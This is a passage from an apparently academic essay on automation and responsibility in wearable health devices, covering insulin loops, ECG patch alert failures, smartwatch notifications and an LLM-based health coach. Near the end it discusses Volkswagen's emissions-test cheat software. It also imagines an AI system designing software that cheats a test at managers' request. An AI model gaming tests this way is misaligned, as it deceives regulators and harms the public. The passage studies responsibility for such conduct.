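In the dosing example, a sensor that reads 60 mg/dl too low would lower the predicted glucose from 210 to 150, below the threshold of 180, so the software would give no correction bolus. Still lower readings could make it reduce the basal dose as well. The wearer's real glucose would rise while her screen showed good values. She and the pump rely on the same sensor, so she could not discover the error by comparing her readings with the pump's doses.

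ADCES recommends checking for ketones, a sign of ketoacidosis, if unexplained high glucose persists, for instance above 300 mg/dl for more than two hours. A sensor with this fault might never show 300. The FDA's advice is more useful here because it has patients use a blood glucose meter when the readings do not match their symptoms or expectations. But the wearer cannot notice a mismatch while asleep.

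### People who build their own loops

Rather than wait for commercial systems, some people with diabetes used the hashtag #WeAreNotWaiting to share open-source algorithms and instructions for connecting existing pumps and sensors, a practice they call looping. Manufacturers did not design the pumps and sensors for this use, and regulators have not approved the homemade systems. The twiist runs Loop, an algorithm that began in this community.

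OpenAPS, an open-source project co-founded by Dana Lewis, published the first of these algorithms. With each decision, its software produces a short text headed "reason", which lists figures such as the target, the correction factor and the expected glucose, followed by the comparison that led to the dose. A wearer can use this text to follow the calculation and look for a wrong setting, but not to tell whether the sensor is wrong, because the software treats the sensor's reading as correct.

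For *Digitized Patients*, Jansky (2023) spent 17 months with loopers in Germany and conducted 28 interviews, mostly with patients, relatives and healthcare professionals. The loopers' apps show graphs of what the algorithm is doing and what it predicts. Not all loopers can program. A carpenter called Marcel followed the instructions step by step and asked a Facebook group about error messages. Marieke, who teaches people about diabetes and loops herself, found the technical vocabulary "like a foreign language". Another looper, Pascal, told his doctors little about the system because he thought it was none of their business. In his case, the online community and the algorithm had taken over some of the work a clinic would usually do, and the clinic might not know how his doses were decided.

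Wiedemann's *Being on standby* gives the most detailed account of what loopers delegate and what they keep doing. It relies mainly on interviews with Olivia and Tomas, who had used their loops since early 2019. Tomas leaves glucose control entirely to the loop at night. He doesn't eat and hardly moves while asleep, so the loop can adjust his glucose without his help, and the alarms that used to wake him have stopped. Olivia can also sleep through the night again.

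During the day, Tomas checks the battery, the insulin left in the pump and the Bluetooth connection. Olivia has to tell the system when she eats, exercises or is under stress, because the glucose sensor cannot detect these before her glucose changes. After she enters a meal or an activity, the algorithm adjusts the insulin. She then looks at the result and changes a setting if it no longer suits her. Tomas says the loop never runs for a year on the same settings.

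Tomas used to estimate his carbohydrates roughly, but the loop needs more exact figures. He wrote an app that stores data on particular dishes, and he likes to go back to the same restaurants because he can enter those dishes quickly.

Wiedemann argues that the work shifts from caring for the body to caring for devices, and that the wearer is constantly "on standby" for the next fault. Olivia carries spare batteries, emergency syringes and another glucose meter, and recharges several devices every night. Tomas remarks that nothing can go wrong with an insulin pen. Wiedemann concedes that her argument is somewhat exaggerated, since the wearers still look after their bodies. Two technically skilled volunteers cannot represent everyone with a pump, and a commercial system may need less tinkering. The two accounts are still good evidence that automation can remove decisions while adding maintenance.

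*Discursive practices of human-machine relations in diabetes management* (Vallentin, 2024) reports preliminary results from German-language interviews with 35 people who use automated systems. The interviewees describe the pump as something that "says" things, "intervenes independently" and forgives people's mistakes. The remark about forgiveness suggests that some wearers still regard a wrong carbohydrate estimate as their own mistake, even when the software compensates for it. This language does not show that they think the pump has intentions, because people also say that a car "refuses" to start.

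### When the wearer does not announce a meal

Engineers test these systems assuming that the wearer does her share of the task. Ngabonziza and colleagues point out that a system can enter an untested state when someone uses it in a way its designers did not intend. Tests can cover only some situations, and mathematical models of the rest are approximate. Their example is a meal that the wearer does not enter. The algorithm can increase the insulin once glucose starts to rise, but this comes late because injected insulin takes time to work.

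Ngabonziza and colleagues tried to detect such meals from glucose and insulin data alone. They used records from an earlier study in which patients ate snacks without a bolus. Only five of the 12 patients who completed that study had enough data, with 55 snacks between them. For each snack, the researchers converted the relation between glucose and insulin, from 30 minutes before the snack to two hours after it, into greyscale images. They trained a small neural network for each patient to distinguish these images from images of the next two and a half hours, which counted as "no meal".

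The networks were right in 60% to 69% of cases, depending on the patient. Guessing would have been right 50% of the time, because there were equally many images of each kind. Even these modest figures may be too high. The researchers made at least 210 images of each kind per patient from as few as seven snacks, so many images came from the same snack. If some of these were in the training data and others in the test data, the network may have recognised the snack instead of learning what an unannounced meal looks like. The "no meal" periods also began only two hours after a snack, when the snack may still have been affecting glucose.

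Accuracy of this kind would not be enough for everyday use. Suppose a day has nine periods, one of them with a forgotten meal, and a detector is right 65% of the time both for periods with a forgotten meal and for those without. It would find the meal on about two days out of three but raise nearly three false alarms every day (35% of eight). If the pump prompted the wearer at each alarm, she would soon have reason to ignore the prompts. If it delivered a meal bolus instead, it would regularly give insulin to someone who had not eaten.

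## ECG patches: software, technicians and missed alerts

Insulin pump wearers know they are supposed to enter their meals, but people wearing a monitored ECG patch have almost nothing to do. A remote server and a technician they will never meet do most of the work. Doctors prescribe these patches for complaints such as palpitations, dizziness and fainting, because a short ECG in the clinic may miss a disturbance that comes and goes.

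### From the heartbeat to the report

The Zio AT, a chest patch from the US company iRhythm, records every heartbeat for up to 14 days. Suppose a wearer's heart pauses for four seconds while he is asleep. The FDA (2024) describes two ways the patch can send a recording of such an event early. The wearer can press a button when he feels something, or an automatic trigger can pick out an event he hasn't noticed. A separate wireless unit, the gateway, receives the data by Bluetooth and sends it over the mobile phone network to iRhythm's server software, called ZEUS.

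On the server, a trained network labels the beats and the rhythm, including any pause of more than three seconds. A technician then checks the pause label and can change it. The doctor who prescribed the patch has listed on a form the events she wants to hear about immediately. If long pauses are on her list, the monitoring service should notify her.

After the wear period, the wearer sends the patch back and the software analyses the whole recording. According to a clearance the FDA (2026) issued in May, this second analysis uses a newer version of the network than the one that labels transmissions during wear. The two versions could therefore label the same pause differently.

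| Step | Who or what does it | Learned model? |
|---|---|---|
| Record the ECG | Patch | No |
| Select an event to send | Wearer or automatic trigger | In the automatic trigger |
| Pass on the data | Gateway | No |
| Label beats and rhythm during wear | Server software | Yes |
| Check and correct the labels | Technician | No |
| Notify the prescriber | Monitoring service, by the prescriber's criteria | None described |
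| Label the full recording after wear | Server software, newer version | Yes |
| Prepare the final report | Technician | No |
| Make the diagnosis | Clinician | No |

The second row is the least certain. The 2023 clearance, reproduced in Innolitics' *K222389 · iRhythm Technologies, Inc. · DQK · Feb 15, 2023 · Cardiovascular*, describes an AI-based "AutoTrigger Engine" in the server software that handles requests from the gateway. The 2026 summary lists this program only for the older version of ZEUS and does not make clear where the automatic trigger now runs.

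While someone is wearing the patch, the technician sees only what the earlier steps pass on, so her review protects the wearer much better against false alarms than against missed alerts.

### Two years without a secondary analysis

Philips offers a similar US service called Mobile Cardiac Outpatient Telemetry. Its server software receives ECG events from wearers' devices and is meant to route them to cardiology technicians. From July 2022 to July 2024, the software ran with a step called "secondary analysis" disabled, so it failed to route some events properly and no technician reviewed them, according to the FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Monitoring Service Application (MSA)* (2024).

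Some of these events met the criteria for notifying the prescriber, but the service did not pass them on. FDA's *Outpatient Telemetry Correction* lists atrial fibrillation, pauses, ventricular tachycardia and AV block among them, and calls the episodes "algorithm-identified". This suggests that the software had recognised the rhythms and that a more accurate network would not have helped. An explanation of the software's labels would not have helped either, because the technician who might have read it never saw the event. The wearer and the doctor had no reason to suspect a missed alert, because the service also doesn't call when it finds nothing urgent.

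The FDA placed the recall in its most serious class and knew of 109 reported injuries and two reported deaths related to the problem. These reports do not show that an earlier call would have prevented the harm. The count could also be too low, because someone who did not know that an alert was missing would have had little reason to attribute an injury to it.

The FDA recorded the cause as "use error", meaning a user's action, or failure to act, that leads to a result the maker did not intend. It did not identify the user. The user was presumably someone at the monitoring service, since wearers and prescribers do not configure the server. The FDA lists the recall as open, so it can still revise the cause. Philips (2025) says that it found a "software configuration issue" itself and that the service is working normally again.

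Both descriptions may be right, but neither explains why the fault lasted two years. It affected software versions 6.5 to 7.4, so it remained after at least one update. Regularly comparing the number of events the software received with the number technicians opened might have exposed the fault much sooner.

The number of people the fault affected is also unclear. Philips refers to "a limited number of patient prescriptions". The FDA lists a quantity of about 130,000, along with 41,282 customers and a single copy of the software in use. It does not define the unit for the quantity, but because only one copy was in use, the figure probably refers to patients or prescriptions. Not all of these necessarily involved a missed event.

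Philips wrote to its customers on 18 December 2024, about five months after the affected period ended. It offered to reprocess the old recordings, but clinicians first had to log on to a website and choose all, some or none of their patients from a list. Philips would then produce a report of any changes for each patient chosen. According to the FDA notice, Philips would not use its routine channels to notify practices of newly discovered urgent events, so clinicians had to find these in the reports. Philips also left it to clinicians to inform patients. A wearer whose doctor had retired or overlooked the letter might never learn that nobody had reviewed part of the recording.

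### The limit on the Zio AT

In the Philips case, someone had switched off part of the system, whereas iRhythm designed the Zio AT to stop transmitting events once it reached a limit. According to FDA's *Warning Letter* (2023), the device could transmit at most 100 events triggered by the wearer and 500 detected automatically. After that, the patch kept recording for the final report but stopped sending data for review. The reason for the limit is redacted in the published letter.

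A limit of 500 automatic transmissions over 14 days averages about 36 a day. A wearer with 50 episodes a day would reach it in ten days, and nobody would review new automatically detected events until the wearer returned the patch. The limit therefore mattered most to people with the most frequent episodes.

iRhythm's labelling did not tell physicians about the limit. Their reports carried a small alert when a device was approaching or had reached it, but no explanation of what the alert meant or what to do. Wearers received no information at all. The FDA (2022) inspectors quoted a manual that told wearers that a normally working patch and gateway "do not flash or make noise". The device gave no sign when it stopped transmitting automatic events either, so a wearer who had read the manual carefully would have concluded that all was well.

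The FDA had cleared iRhythm's device for long-term monitoring of patients who were not in critical care and did not need real-time monitoring, but the company marketed it for "near real-time monitoring" of "high-risk patients". When the agency objected, iRhythm proposed dropping "high-risk" and changing the other phrase to "near real time cardiac event monitoring". The FDA rejected this because the new wording still implied that someone would report dangerous rhythms in time to treat them.

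### Complaints, observations and causes

The FDA inspectors visited iRhythm's site in Cypress, California, in July and August 2022. They counted 28 complaints since June 2019 about episodes serious enough to require notification, but which physicians did not hear about during wear because of the limit. One customer said that a wearer had been in ventricular tachycardia for 32 minutes and lost consciousness, and that the report came a week later. Another complaint concerned a wearer who died after ventricular tachycardia and fibrillation. His physician had asked to be notified immediately of such events but was notified eight days afterwards. A third concerned a wearer who died after complete heart block.

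These complaints do not show whether a prompt call would have saved anyone. The inspectors described the device as a contributing factor in the first death, but their form notes that such observations are not a final decision by the agency. In its warning letter of May 2023, the FDA refers to two deaths among the complaints without determining what caused them. It accuses iRhythm of failing to act on a problem the company had known about since at least 2019, and of reporting the deaths late. The company learned of both on 25 October 2021, but the agency did not receive the reports until September and December 2022.

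The number 28 is hard to interpret without knowing how many wearers reached the limit. Doctors could complain only if they noticed that they should have received a call, which usually happened when they read the final report. iRhythm later reviewed 999,328 complaints of all kinds from March 2019 to August 2022 and sent the FDA 13 more reports. The agency named two complaints about the limit that still lacked a report.

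iRhythm replied that the limit was a "design limitation" and not a nonconformance, meaning a failure to meet requirements, and that it would not add any visual cues. The FDA answered that, by design, wearers should reach the limit only in rare cases, and that they were reaching it more often than expected. The company also explained that it notified clinicians as a wearer approached the limit and offered them a replacement patch. If it could not reach the clinician, it proposed sending a new device directly to the wearer. The agency objected that the wearer would still not know about the limit or what to do with the second device.

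iRhythm was right that the device was doing what its engineers had designed it to do. But a doctor who had asked for immediate notification could not plan for a service that might stop partway through the fortnight, because she did not know that it could. This is opacity of the allocation, and knowing how the network labels a rhythm would not have reduced it.

iRhythm (2024) states that physicians agree with its final reports 99% of the time. This figure does not measure timeliness, and a final report that correctly identifies a dangerous rhythm can still arrive a week too late.

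### Incomplete forms and a blacked-out algorithm

Other recordings went unread for administrative reasons. If a wearer's registration was incomplete, ZEUS still collected the ECG, but nobody could read it. According to the FDA, iRhythm had known this since 2017. FDA inspectors examined 39 such cases, including some in which the clinician had asked for immediate notification of life-threatening rhythms. In some cases, the company had enough information to identify the patient and was waiting only for billing or insurance details.

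iRhythm replied that Medicare's billing rules required the registration data. In September 2022, it began a recall to inform doctors that monitoring could not start until registration was complete. This at least told them where they stood, but until then a patient could wear a working patch for days while his recordings waited for an insurance number.

The inspectors also found that some devices had shipped with a previous patient's data still on reused circuit boards. They worried that this data might use up the new wearer's transmissions and so cause missed alerts, but this remained unconfirmed. iRhythm's own tests later indicated that the boards would not retain the heartbeat data used to detect arrhythmias, and the company's response appeared adequate to the FDA.

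One of the FDA's objections concerned how an algorithm worked. In September 2019, iRhythm adjusted an algorithm to improve its performance for certain events, and decided that the change would not significantly affect any clinical outcome. It did not apply for a new clearance, which requires a maker to show that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The FDA replied that such a change could cause the system to miss arrhythmias, and that the company needed data from patients to rule this out.

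Redactions in the published letter hide which algorithm iRhythm changed, which aspect of its performance improved and for which events. Even a cardiologist who understands these networks cannot tell from the letter whether her patients were better or worse off after September 2019. Secrecy makes the model opaque here, but the letter does not link the change to any of the missed notifications it describes.

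### What has changed since

In October 2024, the FDA cleared the Zio AT twice. The first clearance, issued on 21 October (FDA, 2024), covered changes iRhythm had already made to the patch and gateway, including a move from 2G to the faster LTE network. iRhythm said it had originally made these changes "via letter to file", meaning it had documented them internally instead of applying for clearance. The second, issued nine days later, covered new design features and labelling that iRhythm planned to introduce in 2025 to address the warning letter.

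The transmission limit does not appear in the FDA's public summary of the second clearance, so readers cannot tell from it whether iRhythm removed the limit, raised it or only explained it better. The wearer's instructions may well be clearer now, but a doctor cannot learn from the summary when the device stops transmitting.

MedTech Dive reported that the company also expanded its regulatory and quality staff from 20 to more than 100 people in two years. In July 2024, the FDA made further observations after inspecting iRhythm's facilities. iRhythm then announced that it would rebuild its whole quality system, and it postponed the application for its next device, Zio MCT. An analyst thought the delay could help the company integrate its technicians into its regulatory processes. iRhythm had submitted the application by autumn 2025. It had hoped to launch the device in 2026, but Quartr's *iRhythm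 Technologies (IRTC) Q3 2025 earnings summary* lists a June 2026 investor event at which the target was 2027. The FDA's page for the warning letter has no notice that the agency has closed the case.

The 2023 clearance excluded critical care patients. In the more specific clearance of May 2026, the FDA states that ZEUS is not intended to detect or give notice of life-threatening arrhythmias, or for patients at elevated risk of events that need immediate intervention. Yet the same document lists ventricular fibrillation and complete heart block among the rhythms the network identifies. The software may label such a rhythm correctly, but the wearer cannot count on being contacted in time.

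## Watches, wristbands and AI health coaches: which model is speaking

Someone who wears an ECG patch has a doctor who ordered the test and a technician who may look at the recording, but most people who buy a smartwatch have neither. The watch's software selects the readings, assesses them and determines whether to send a notification, which the wearer then has to interpret. A single watch can also contain several models that its maker developed for different purposes and tested in different ways, and their results all appear on the same screen.

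### From reflected light to a notification

An Apple Watch uses photoplethysmography (PPG), which shines green light into the wrist and measures how much is reflected. Each heartbeat pushes more blood through the vessels under the skin, and blood absorbs green light, so the reflection dips with every beat. The time between consecutive dips gives the interval between heartbeats. FDA's *Medical Device Development Tool (MDDT) Summary of Evidence and Basis of Qualification* describes the same sensor. Unlike an ECG, PPG infers the heart's rhythm from the pulse.

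In atrial fibrillation, the intervals vary without a pattern. Intervals of 800, 810, 795 and 805 milliseconds suggest a regular rhythm, while 620, 940, 710 and 1,050 could mean atrial fibrillation. But a few extra beats or a moving hand can also make one minute look irregular, so Apple's software waits for several irregular readings. Innolitics' *Irregular Rhythm Notification Feature*, a copy of the FDA's 2018 summary, describes the original procedure:

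1. When the wearer is still, the watch tries to record one minute of intervals (a tachogram) about every four hours. It discards recordings with too few pulses.
2. An algorithm labels each tachogram as irregular or not.
3. If five out of six consecutive tachograms within 48 hours are irregular, the watch notifies the wearer.

The wearer cannot start an analysis herself. After a notification, she can look up when the irregular tachograms occurred, but she cannot see results that fell short of the notification threshold. Someone with four irregular tachograms out of six therefore sees the same as someone with none. The schedule has changed since 2018. According to the American College of Cardiology, the watch checks every two hours, and more often after an irregular reading.

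Other makers have different rules. Fitbit's software checks more continuously and requires at least 30 minutes of irregular rhythm, according to *Artificial intelligence-enabled atrial fibrillation detection using smartwatches*. A person whose heart is irregular for ten minutes at a time could in principle reach Apple's count over two days without meeting Fitbit's rule, so an Apple Watch could alert her when a Fitbit would not.

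### What the Apple Heart Study measured

The Apple Heart Study, published in 2019, tested Apple's rule on 419,297 people with no known atrial fibrillation, who enrolled through an app and used their own phones and watches. Anyone who received a notification had a video consultation and was then sent an ECG patch to wear for up to seven days.

*Wearable Devices for Arrhythmia Detection* reports that 2,161 participants (0.52%) received a notification over a median of 117 days. The *2021 ISHNE/HRS/EHRA/APHRS Expert Collaborative Statement on mHealth in Arrhythmia Management* puts the share at 3.2% among those aged 65 or older. Of the 450 people who returned a patch with usable data, 153 (34%) had atrial fibrillation while wearing it. But when a notification came during the patch recording, the ECG confirmed atrial fibrillation in 84% of cases.

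The two percentages differ because atrial fibrillation can come and go. The 84% is how often a notification was right at the time, and the 34% is how often a later week of monitoring found the condition. Neither shows how many people with atrial fibrillation received no notification, because the study sent patches only to people the software had flagged. Only about a fifth of those people contributed usable patch data. The later article *What's the best way to leverage 31 million days of ECG data?* describes the sensitivity of such watches in different populations as unknown.

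The data Apple gave the FDA in 2018 show the effect of the five-out-of-six rule. In 226 people who had already received one notification, a single irregular tachogram coincided with atrial fibrillation 66.6% of the time, which missed the study's main goal. For full notifications the figure was 78.9% (45 of 57 people), and the FDA accepted this as supporting evidence. Fitbit's stricter rule reached 98.2%, according to Innolitics. Yet Fitbit's software notified about 1% of people in its own large study, roughly twice Apple's share, perhaps because its participants were older and the software checked them more continuously.

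### High blood pressure without a cuff

In September 2025, the FDA cleared an Apple Watch feature that looks for signs of hypertension, or persistent high blood pressure. It uses the same optical sensor but gives no blood pressure reading. Apple (2025) describes the steps in a validation document:

1. About every two hours, the watch records 60 seconds of PPG while the wearer is still.
2. A deep learning network reduces each recording to a set of features. Apple trained it on recordings without any blood pressure data.
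3. Simpler linear models, trained on recordings paired with readings from home cuffs, turn the features into a risk score.
4. The software leaves out recordings made during sleep, averages the remaining scores over 30 days and compares the average with a threshold.

A wearer who is awake for 16 hours a day could contribute about 240 recordings in 30 days, from which she gets one notification or none. Suppose the threshold is 0.60 (an invented figure). A wearer averaging 0.61 gets a notification and one averaging 0.59 does not, although their blood vessels may hardly differ. Apple chose its threshold to keep false alarms low, which means missing more people with hypertension. That choice is partly a value judgement that Apple made for every wearer.

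For the validation study, Apple recruited 2,229 people without a diagnosis of hypertension, some of them because they were at higher risk. They wore the watch for 30 days and measured their blood pressure with a cuff twice a day. Of the 1,863 with enough data, 585 had hypertension, defined as an average of at least 130/80. The software notified 241 of them, a sensitivity of 41.2%. Sensitivity was 53.7% for those with an average of at least 135/85 and 29.6% for the milder cases.

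It also notified 99 of the 1,278 people without hypertension, so its specificity was 92.3%. Fifty-three of these 99 people had elevated blood pressure that was still below the cut-off. A notification could still be useful to them, even though the study counted it as an error.

### What a notification means, and what silence means

A wearer wants to know how likely she is to have hypertension now that the watch has or has not notified her. This depends on how common the condition is among people like her. The table applies Apple's results to two groups of 1,000 wearers:

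| | 10% have hypertension | 40% have hypertension |
|---|---|---|
| Notified, with hypertension | 41 | 165 |
| Notified, without hypertension | 70 | 46 |
| Not notified, with hypertension | 59 | 235 |
| Not notified, without hypertension | 830 | 554 |
| **Chance of hypertension after a notification** | 41 / 111 = 37% | 165 / 211 = 78% |
| **Chance of hypertension without a notification** | 59 / 889 = 7% | 235 / 789 = 30% |

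The same notification is usually a false alarm in a group where 10% of people have hypertension and usually correct in a group where 40% do. Getting no notification lowers a person's chance of hypertension only a little, from 10% to 7% in the first group and from 40% to 30% in the second.

The American Academy of Family Physicians' *Smartwatch Screening for Hypertension* gives the same results as likelihood ratios of 5.35 for a notification and 0.64 for its absence. A doctor multiplies the patient's previous odds by whichever ratio applies. For example, odds of 1 to 9 become 5.35 to 9 after a notification, which is again a probability of 37%.

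The table assumes the software performs equally well in both groups. Apple found higher sensitivity and lower specificity in people who were older or had a higher body mass index, so the real figures for a high-risk group would differ somewhat. The study also lasted only 30 days, whereas the watch repeats its assessment every 30 days. Over a year, more people with hypertension should receive a notification, but so will more people without it.

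In February 2026, Jordana Cohen and colleagues published an analysis in JAMA of how the notifications would change the probability that a US adult has hypertension. TechTarget reports that they based it on the finding that 58.8% of people with undiagnosed hypertension receive no alert. ConsultantLive's *Apple Watch Hypertension Notifications May Give False Reassurance* names the main worry in its title. A false alarm leads to a week of measurements and perhaps some anxiety, but someone who assumes that no alert means normal blood pressure may leave hypertension untreated for years.

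Apple tells wearers during set-up that not everyone with hypertension will be notified. A notification comes with advice to measure blood pressure at home for seven days and consult a doctor. The wearer still has to judge whether she belongs to a high-risk group and decide whether to have her blood pressure checked if the watch never notifies her.

A usability study of the older rhythm feature provides some evidence of how people interpret the lack of a notification. Of 37 participants, 36 indicated that it would not affect their medical decisions. They answered in a simulated home about an hour after setting up the app. The result is encouraging, but it is weak evidence of how someone would interpret three years of wearing the watch without a notification.

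### Scores that no instrument can check

Makers also combine several measurements into scores for sleep, stress, readiness or recovery. A blood pressure cuff can show whether a hypertension notification was right, and an ECG can do the same for a rhythm notification, but no instrument measures readiness because each maker defines it for itself.

Apple's AFib History feature, for people already diagnosed with atrial fibrillation, estimates the share of the past week that the wearer spent in atrial fibrillation, which can be checked against an ECG patch. In a study that the FDA summarises, the estimate was within five percentage points of the patch's measurement for 260 of 280 people. The result is less impressive because most participants had atrial fibrillation either not at all or almost constantly that week, and only six were between 33% and 95%.

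A sleep score has no right answer of this kind. Apple's new one takes account of how long the wearer sleeps and how consistent her bedtime is, among other things, according to Medical Economics (2025). Suppose two makers use only these two inputs and both give a certain night 90 points for duration and 40 for bedtime. With invented weights, their scores could be:

maker A: 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 40 = 75

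maker B: 0.4 × 90 + 0.6 × 40 = 60

Both makers measured correctly, but they disagree about how much a late bedtime matters. If a maker does not disclose its weights, a wearer whose score falls from 75 to 60 cannot tell whether it fell because she slept too little or because she went to bed too late.

Researchers can check the inputs, for instance by comparing a watch's heart rate variability readings with an ECG, or its sleep times with a laboratory recording of brain activity. Accurate inputs alone do not make the score meaningful, so researchers can also test whether it predicts something useful, such as athletic performance the next day. A stress score based on heart rate variability would also have the Tübingen team's difficulty telling fear from exertion.

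### When the model changes and the message does not

In October 2021, the FDA cleared a new version of Apple's irregular rhythm notification that used a different model. According to the FDA summary reproduced by Innolitics, a convolutional neural network now labelled the tachograms. Apple developed it with data from studies that had collected over three million pulse recordings from more than 2,500 people. In a validation study, the software notified 124 of 140 people with atrial fibrillation and two of 292 without it.

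The new version did well, but the wearer's interactions with the app stayed the same. Someone who received one notification before installing the new version and another afterwards could have had her pulse assessed by two different models without noticing.

Since 2023, Apple has been able to make some further changes without a new application, because the FDA approved a plan for them in advance. According to Innolitics, the plan allows Apple to retrain the network, move the threshold at which a tachogram counts as irregular, or change how many irregular tachograms trigger a notification. Apple must first show that the new version performs as well as the old one. It must also describe each change in the instructions for use, on its website and in the Health app, where wearers will learn of it only if they look.

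A change that keeps average performance the same can still alter one person's results. If Apple required four irregular tachograms instead of five, a wearer who regularly has four would start receiving notifications. She might think her heart had got worse, when only the rule had changed.

Scores sold as wellness features often need no FDA clearance, so changes to them may have no public summary. When a maker revises the formula behind a score, it can recalculate old scores, which changes the wearer's past readings, or leave them alone, which puts results from two formulas on the same graph. Either way, the wearer needs to know the date of the change and the software version behind each reading before she can interpret a trend.

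### One question to a coach built on a language model

Some makers now let wearers ask about their data in ordinary language. The answers come from a large language model, a network trained on huge amounts of text to produce text. *The Anatomy of a Personal Health Agent* (Heydari, Gu and colleagues, 2025) mentions digital coaches and advisers from the wearable companies Whoop and Oura. Google tested a prototype called Insights Explorer with volunteer Fitbit users and collected their questions from October 2024 to February 2025.

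Heydari and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, then designed a research system called the Personal Health Agent. They state that it does not describe any product, so commercial coaches may work differently. It consists of an orchestrator and three "agents", which are language models with different instructions and tools. In their main example, a user asks what her biggest sleep problem is and how she can improve it. Going by the roles that Heydari and colleagues describe, the question passes through the system like this:

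| Step | Component | What it does | What the wearer sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assign | Orchestrator | Splits the question into tasks and chooses the agents | Nothing |
| Compute | Data science agent | Writes an analysis plan, turns it into code and runs the code on her Fitbit data | The resulting numbers |
| Interpret | Domain expert agent | Compares the numbers with medical knowledge and her records | Recommended ranges and an explanation |
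| Advise | Health coach agent | Asks about her habits before it recommends anything | Questions, and later advice |
| Combine | Orchestrator | Merges the results, reviews the draft and revises it | One reply |

According to the reply, her sleep duration is fine, but deep sleep makes up only about 12.7% of it, below the recommended 20–25%. Her readiness score averages 48.9, below the ideal range of 70 to 100. The reply describes the two as "likely related" and follows with a question about her bedtime routine.

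The reply gives the wearer all these statements in the same friendly tone, but they have very different foundations. The 12.7% is calculated from the watch's own estimates of sleep stages. The recommended range is a medical claim, which she could look up. The link between deep sleep and readiness is a guess, and it may be uninformative. If the readiness formula already includes sleep, the two numbers are related because the maker calculates one partly from the other. The reply also cites the National Sleep Foundation for the effect of deep sleep on "your readiness score", although device makers invent these scores themselves.

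The calculation can also go wrong. If the data science agent's code crashes, the system sends the error message back to the agent, which tries again until the code runs. But code that runs can still measure the wrong thing. To answer "Am I getting more fit?", the agent has to choose a definition of fitness, which might be based on daily steps and resting heart rate. Heydari and colleagues designed it to give at least one suitable interpretation, not all of them. A wearer who took up swimming and walked less could get a discouraging answer without learning that a different definition would have changed it.

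Agreement among the agents does not amount to a second opinion, because in the experiments they all used models from Google's Gemini 2 family and may make the same mistakes.

The more recent *A Task-Oriented Multi-Agent Framework for Complex Wearable Health Analysis* (2026) proposes a system that would make such answers easier to check. It records each intention it finds in a question, the tasks that follow from it, and the results that one agent passes to the next. This comes close to what Creel calls run transparency, though it helps the wearer only if the maker lets her see the record. The same paper describes HealthClaw, a system that determines after a conversation whether to update the user's profile or its other stored memories. An answer may therefore depend on a remark the wearer made months earlier and has forgotten.

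### How Google's researchers tested the system

Heydari and colleagues tested the agents separately and together on ten tasks, with more than 7,000 human ratings. Another language model graded 354 analysis plans from each of two versions of the data science agent, after the team had compared its grading with that of human experts. The medical agent answered 2,145 multiple-choice questions and proposed diagnoses for 1,511 symptom descriptions. Health coaches and ordinary users assessed the coaching conversations.

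To test the complete system, Heydari and colleagues used data from a study of 1,165 Fitbit users who had also given blood samples and filled in questionnaires. They picked 50 of these users, five for each of ten common health profiles. Twenty users and five coaching experts then rated conversations about each of the 50 people from three versions of the system. The team concludes that its specialised agents had an advantage and that the whole system is promising for real use.

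The testing was extensive for a research prototype, but it measured the quality of plans, answers and conversations, not whether anyone slept better afterwards. The raters of the complete system were also judging conversations based on other people's data. They could notice a rude or illogical reply, but not a problem that only the wearer might know about, such as having lent her watch to her brother that week.

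### Do wearers gain control?

Heydari and colleagues regard such systems as a way to empower consumers, and this view has some merit. A conventional app shows the graphs its designers thought of. With a coach, a wearer can explore her own data without a programmer, even if the designers didn't anticipate her question. She can ask, for example, for her average resting heart rate on days when her sleep score was above 86, which is one of the example questions in the paper.

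*Exploring Human-Tech Hybridity at the Intersection of Extended Cognition and Distributed Agency* (2018) gives a more mixed picture, based on people's experiences with activity trackers. It examines how wearers and trackers solve tasks together and how wearers develop new skills, and it describes an "agency pendulum" in which influence keeps moving between the person and the device. For example, a tracker may start recording sleep by itself but depend on the wearer to enter what she ate. On this view, using a tracker can increase a person's control in one situation and reduce it in another.

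The philosopher Howard (2021) is more critical. In *Wearables, the Marketplace and Efficiency in Healthcare*, he argues that technology companies promote an "overwhelmingly positive narrative" about wearables, in which the remaining obstacles are technical, such as short battery life. He thinks it treats all users as independent individuals with similar needs, and so neglects those who differ. He also cites the concern that people who are told they control their health may be blamed when they fall ill.

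Howard wrote before the hypertension feature existed, but Apple's validation document supports part of his criticism. In it, Apple says the feature notifies "nearly half" of users with hypertension, but the figure was 41.2%. Apple also suggests that the feature could improve quality of life and longevity, although the study only compared notifications with cuff readings over 30 days.

Howard accepts that people with enough health literacy may benefit from such devices. The hypertension notification shows why the benefit could be uneven. A wearer who has a blood pressure cuff and a doctor can find out within a week whether the watch was right, but someone who has neither cannot check the warning.

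## Machine agency and responsibility

Google's researchers call the components of their coaching system "agents", and sociologists write about the agency of wristbands and pacemakers. The word matters because people usually hold an agent responsible for what it does. If a device is an agent, its maker might argue that the device shares the blame when a wearer is harmed.

### Causing and intending

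*AI, agency and responsibility* (Johnson and Verdicchio, 2018) avoids this conclusion by separating two meanings of "agency". Causal agency is the power to bring something about, and intentional agency is the capacity to act on an intention. An alarm clock has only causal agency, while a friend who remembers to tell you it is time to go has both, and only the friend deserves praise. Machine agency, which implies no intentions, is a kind of causal agency.

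Johnson and Verdicchio's main example is the Volkswagen fraud. In 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency discovered that the company's diesel cars contained software that recognised emissions tests. The software turned on emission-reducing equipment during a test and turned it off in normal driving, when emissions could reach 40 times the legal limit. The fraud depended on the software, but Johnson and Verdicchio know of nobody who held it responsible.

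They call the combination of people and software "triadic agency". A user delegates a goal, a designer creates an artefact to achieve it, and the artefact does its part. By "user" they mean whoever commissions the artefact, so at Volkswagen the user was top management, not the driver. All three produce the result, but responsibility always falls on people.

The practical reason to hold people responsible is that those who expect to answer for harm have a motive to prevent it. Johnson and Verdicchio imagine a future in which managers ask for a cheap car that passes a test, and an AI system designs software that cheats on it. Investigators would then have to ask what the managers were thinking when they delegated the goal, and whether the engineers who built the AI system had neglected to keep it within the law. Johnson and Verdicchio also claim that computation and intention are different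 kinds of thing, though they admit they have no decisive evidence. The practical argument works without this claim, as long as blaming a device does not make it or its successors safer.

The triad fits wearables less well, because it has no place for the wearer or the clinician. A wearer who enters carbohydrates in her insulin pump that she has not eaten acts intentionally and changes the dose. A doctor who chooses a defibrillator's rate limit also affects what it does, though she did not commission or design it.

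### Passing on a signal or changing it

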